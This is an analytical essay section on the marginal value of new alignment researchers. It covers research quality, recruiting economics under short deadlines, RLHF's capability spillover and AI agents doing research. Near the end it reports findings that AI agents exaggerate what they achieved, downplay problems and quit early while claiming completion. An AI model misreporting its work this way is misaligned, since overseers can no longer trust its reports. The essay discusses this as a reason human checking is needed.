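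We can learn from older fields how unequally credit tends to be distributed and how poorly committees predict it, but not which alignment researchers are producing the value. A funder who treats citations as a measure of value might concentrate money on a popular approach that fails. Spreading money among approaches is safer when nobody can check the results for years.

### Faults that better methods could fix

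In medicine, auditors estimated that about 85% of research had avoidable faults or was never published. Alignment researchers have barely started to measure such problems in their own field. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one person checked ten alignment papers for five good research practices. For one practice, the plausible range for the share of papers that follow it had an upper limit of 27.8%, which is what the standard formula gives when none of ten papers does. Even at that limit, about 72% of alignment papers would not follow the practice.

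Another practice was worst-case evaluation, which tests how badly a method can fail instead of how well it does on average. None of the papers on interpretability did this, and neither did those on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But the sample had only ten papers across four research areas, with two or three in each, so these zeros could easily be chance. The researchers have registered a larger study of at least 30 papers, and two people will check each paper.

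A lack of worst-case testing matters more in alignment than it might elsewhere, because a method that works in 99% of cases may be of little use against a system that looks for the other 1%. Authors can at least partly fix this by running more tests. If most papers do leave these tests out, a newcomer who is good at breaking other people's methods could add more than one who proposes another method.

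The pilot can't show how much of the research is useless, because an interpretability paper without worst-case tests may still contain a correct and useful discovery. It also doesn't cover abandoned projects, the counterpart of medicine's unpublished trials. Nobody seems to have counted abandoned projects in alignment.

### One solution or many partial ones

In the earlier growth models, 10% more researchers produced 10% more progress if every result added to the total, but 3–5% more if only the best result counted.

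Some alignment research fits the first model. A test that catches deceptive answers and a monitor that catches misuse of a computer can each be useful even if incomplete. Wentworth's hard problem is more like a proof, which is valuable only once someone finds it.

His complaint does not by itself imply that newcomers add little compared with existing researchers. Suppose 60 of 600 researchers work on the hard problem, and newcomers choose it just as often. Adding 60 newcomers then puts six more people on it, an increase of 10%. If everyone's chance of success is small and independent, the field's chance of solving the problem also rises by nearly 10%. When researchers avoid the problem, the average and marginal contributions both fall. But a newcomer who is certain to work on it adds as much as ten typical newcomers, so which problem recruits choose matters more than how many recruits there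 are.

Ability also matters more when only the best result counts, because weaker newcomers then add very little. Ngo's case for recruiting exceptional people is strongest for that kind of research and weaker for research whose results accumulate.

Nobody knows which model fits alignment as a whole. People who think current methods will mostly work, with improvements, should expect ordinary researchers to be useful, while those who think all current methods will fail on more capable systems should expect most of today's work to be worth little, whoever does it.

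### Research that might do harm

Citation studies treat the least influential papers as worth about nothing, but a very influential alignment paper could do more harm than good if it made AI more powerful without making it safer.

The main example is RLHF. According to *What just happened?*, researchers with safety motives developed it at OpenAI, and it then helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. *What just happened?* responds by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained with feedback to those from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This finding is good evidence that RLHF made models much more useful, but not that nobody else would have developed it soon afterwards.

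It is harder to judge whether the speed-up was harmful. The post's author is not confident that it was, because that depends on how the next decades would otherwise have gone. Others argue that people learned about AI's dangers earlier because capable systems appeared earlier.

The risk also depends on the topic. In a discussion under *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one researcher doubted that interpretability had yet led to any major advance in AI capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. A newcomer who works on interpretability may therefore pose less of this risk than one who makes models better at following instructions.

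Recruits can also leave for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. A commenter on Bergal's post reports that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. At that ratio, their career choices do net harm only if each capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The same commenter thought one additional safety researcher would make up for as many as 100 capabilities researchers.

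Another commenter illustrated why that might be. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 in safety, adding 500 people to each changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement only if the ratio is what matters. If alignment depends mainly on how many years remain, then 5% more capabilities researchers could do harm even while the ratio improves. And as RLHF shows, safety work can also affect capabilities.

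### A short deadline

A new physicist can spend years learning and still have three decades of useful work ahead, but someone joining alignment may have less time if the most important work has to be finished before AI systems become much more capable. The table shows what share of the remaining time a newcomer could spend working at full effectiveness.

| Time needed to become useful | 2 years left | 5 years left | 15 years left |
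|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 year | 50% | 80% | 93% |
| 3 years | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The case for recruiting depends much more on the deadline than the case for doing research oneself. Suppose a recruiter spends a year bringing people into the field, each of whom then needs a year to learn and is half as productive as the recruiter would have been. With 15 years left, the recruiter breaks even by bringing in one additional person for every six or seven years of recruiting. With three years left, the recruiter needs to bring in two additional people for each year of recruiting. With two years left, the recruits would finish learning too late to contribute.

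80,000 Hours argues that BlueDot has been well worth its staff's time. If its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now working in the field 10% more likely to enter it, they added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. Seven people work at BlueDot, which started in 2021, so this comes to about three careers per staff-year, enough to break even with three years left. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 3% BlueDot would bring in fewer than one additional person per staff-year. That would still be worthwhile with 15 years left, but not with three. Both calculations also assume that the recruits don't just take jobs from other candidates.

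People may need less time to become useful than the table's longest row assumes. According to one reply under Bergal's post, people have often started doing useful work within a year, including some university students. But the tasks that newcomers can learn quickly may not be the most important ones. Wentworth's critics and supporters both accept that difficult theoretical work can go for years without visible results. If each step in such work depends on the one before, adding people won't speed it up much.

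### AI systems that do research

Another commenter in the same discussion thought that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with the research ability of the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. On this view, AI may overtake newcomers before they become useful, so mentors have little reason to train them.

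One reply was that capable newcomers already use AI to learn, and that models can fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who would have needed three years to become useful might now need six months. In the table above, with two years left, that raises the useful share of their time from zero to 75%. Rapid progress in AI may therefore shorten both the time left and the training needed. The first commenter agreed that nobody needed five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that someone who knew little about AI safety and whose job was to manage a group of AI agents would soon be replaceable by another agent.

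AI could make some newcomers more valuable and others less. Suppose a study takes a researcher 1,000 hours: 100 to choose the question and judge the results, and 900 to write code and run experiments. If AI agents reduce the 900 hours to 45, the study takes 145 hours, and the researcher can do about seven times as many. A newcomer with good judgement gains as much from this as a veteran, but one who can only write code and run experiments is no longer needed, because the veteran's agents do that work.

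This is awkward for training programmes, which have often selected for those technical skills. For the main research track of its summer 2026 cohort, MATS scored applicants 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution (including 28% for machine-learning and software engineering) and 15% on soft skills. It also used language models to screen and score the applications. New researchers have traditionally learned judgement by running experiments, and they may need another way to learn it if agents take over that work.

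People still have to check what the agents produce. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that AI systems often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on larger, harder tasks, which include much of the work researchers would like to hand over.

Suppose agents finish ten studies a month and one researcher can check four of them. A second researcher who checks equally well doubles the number of results the field can trust. A third adds only two, and a fourth adds none.

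A careless checker can do harm, though. If three of ten studies are wrong and a newcomer notices only one, the field ends up trusting nine studies, two of which are false. Checking requires enough knowledge to doubt a convincing report, so it is hard to give to a complete beginner.

The cost of computing weakens the case for adding newcomers. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 worth of computing. The programme could give the $24,000 to an experienced researcher instead, whose agents might produce as much with it as the newcomer would. In that case the newcomer adds only another person to choose questions and check results. That can still be a lot if the experienced researcher already has more agents than one person can properly check.
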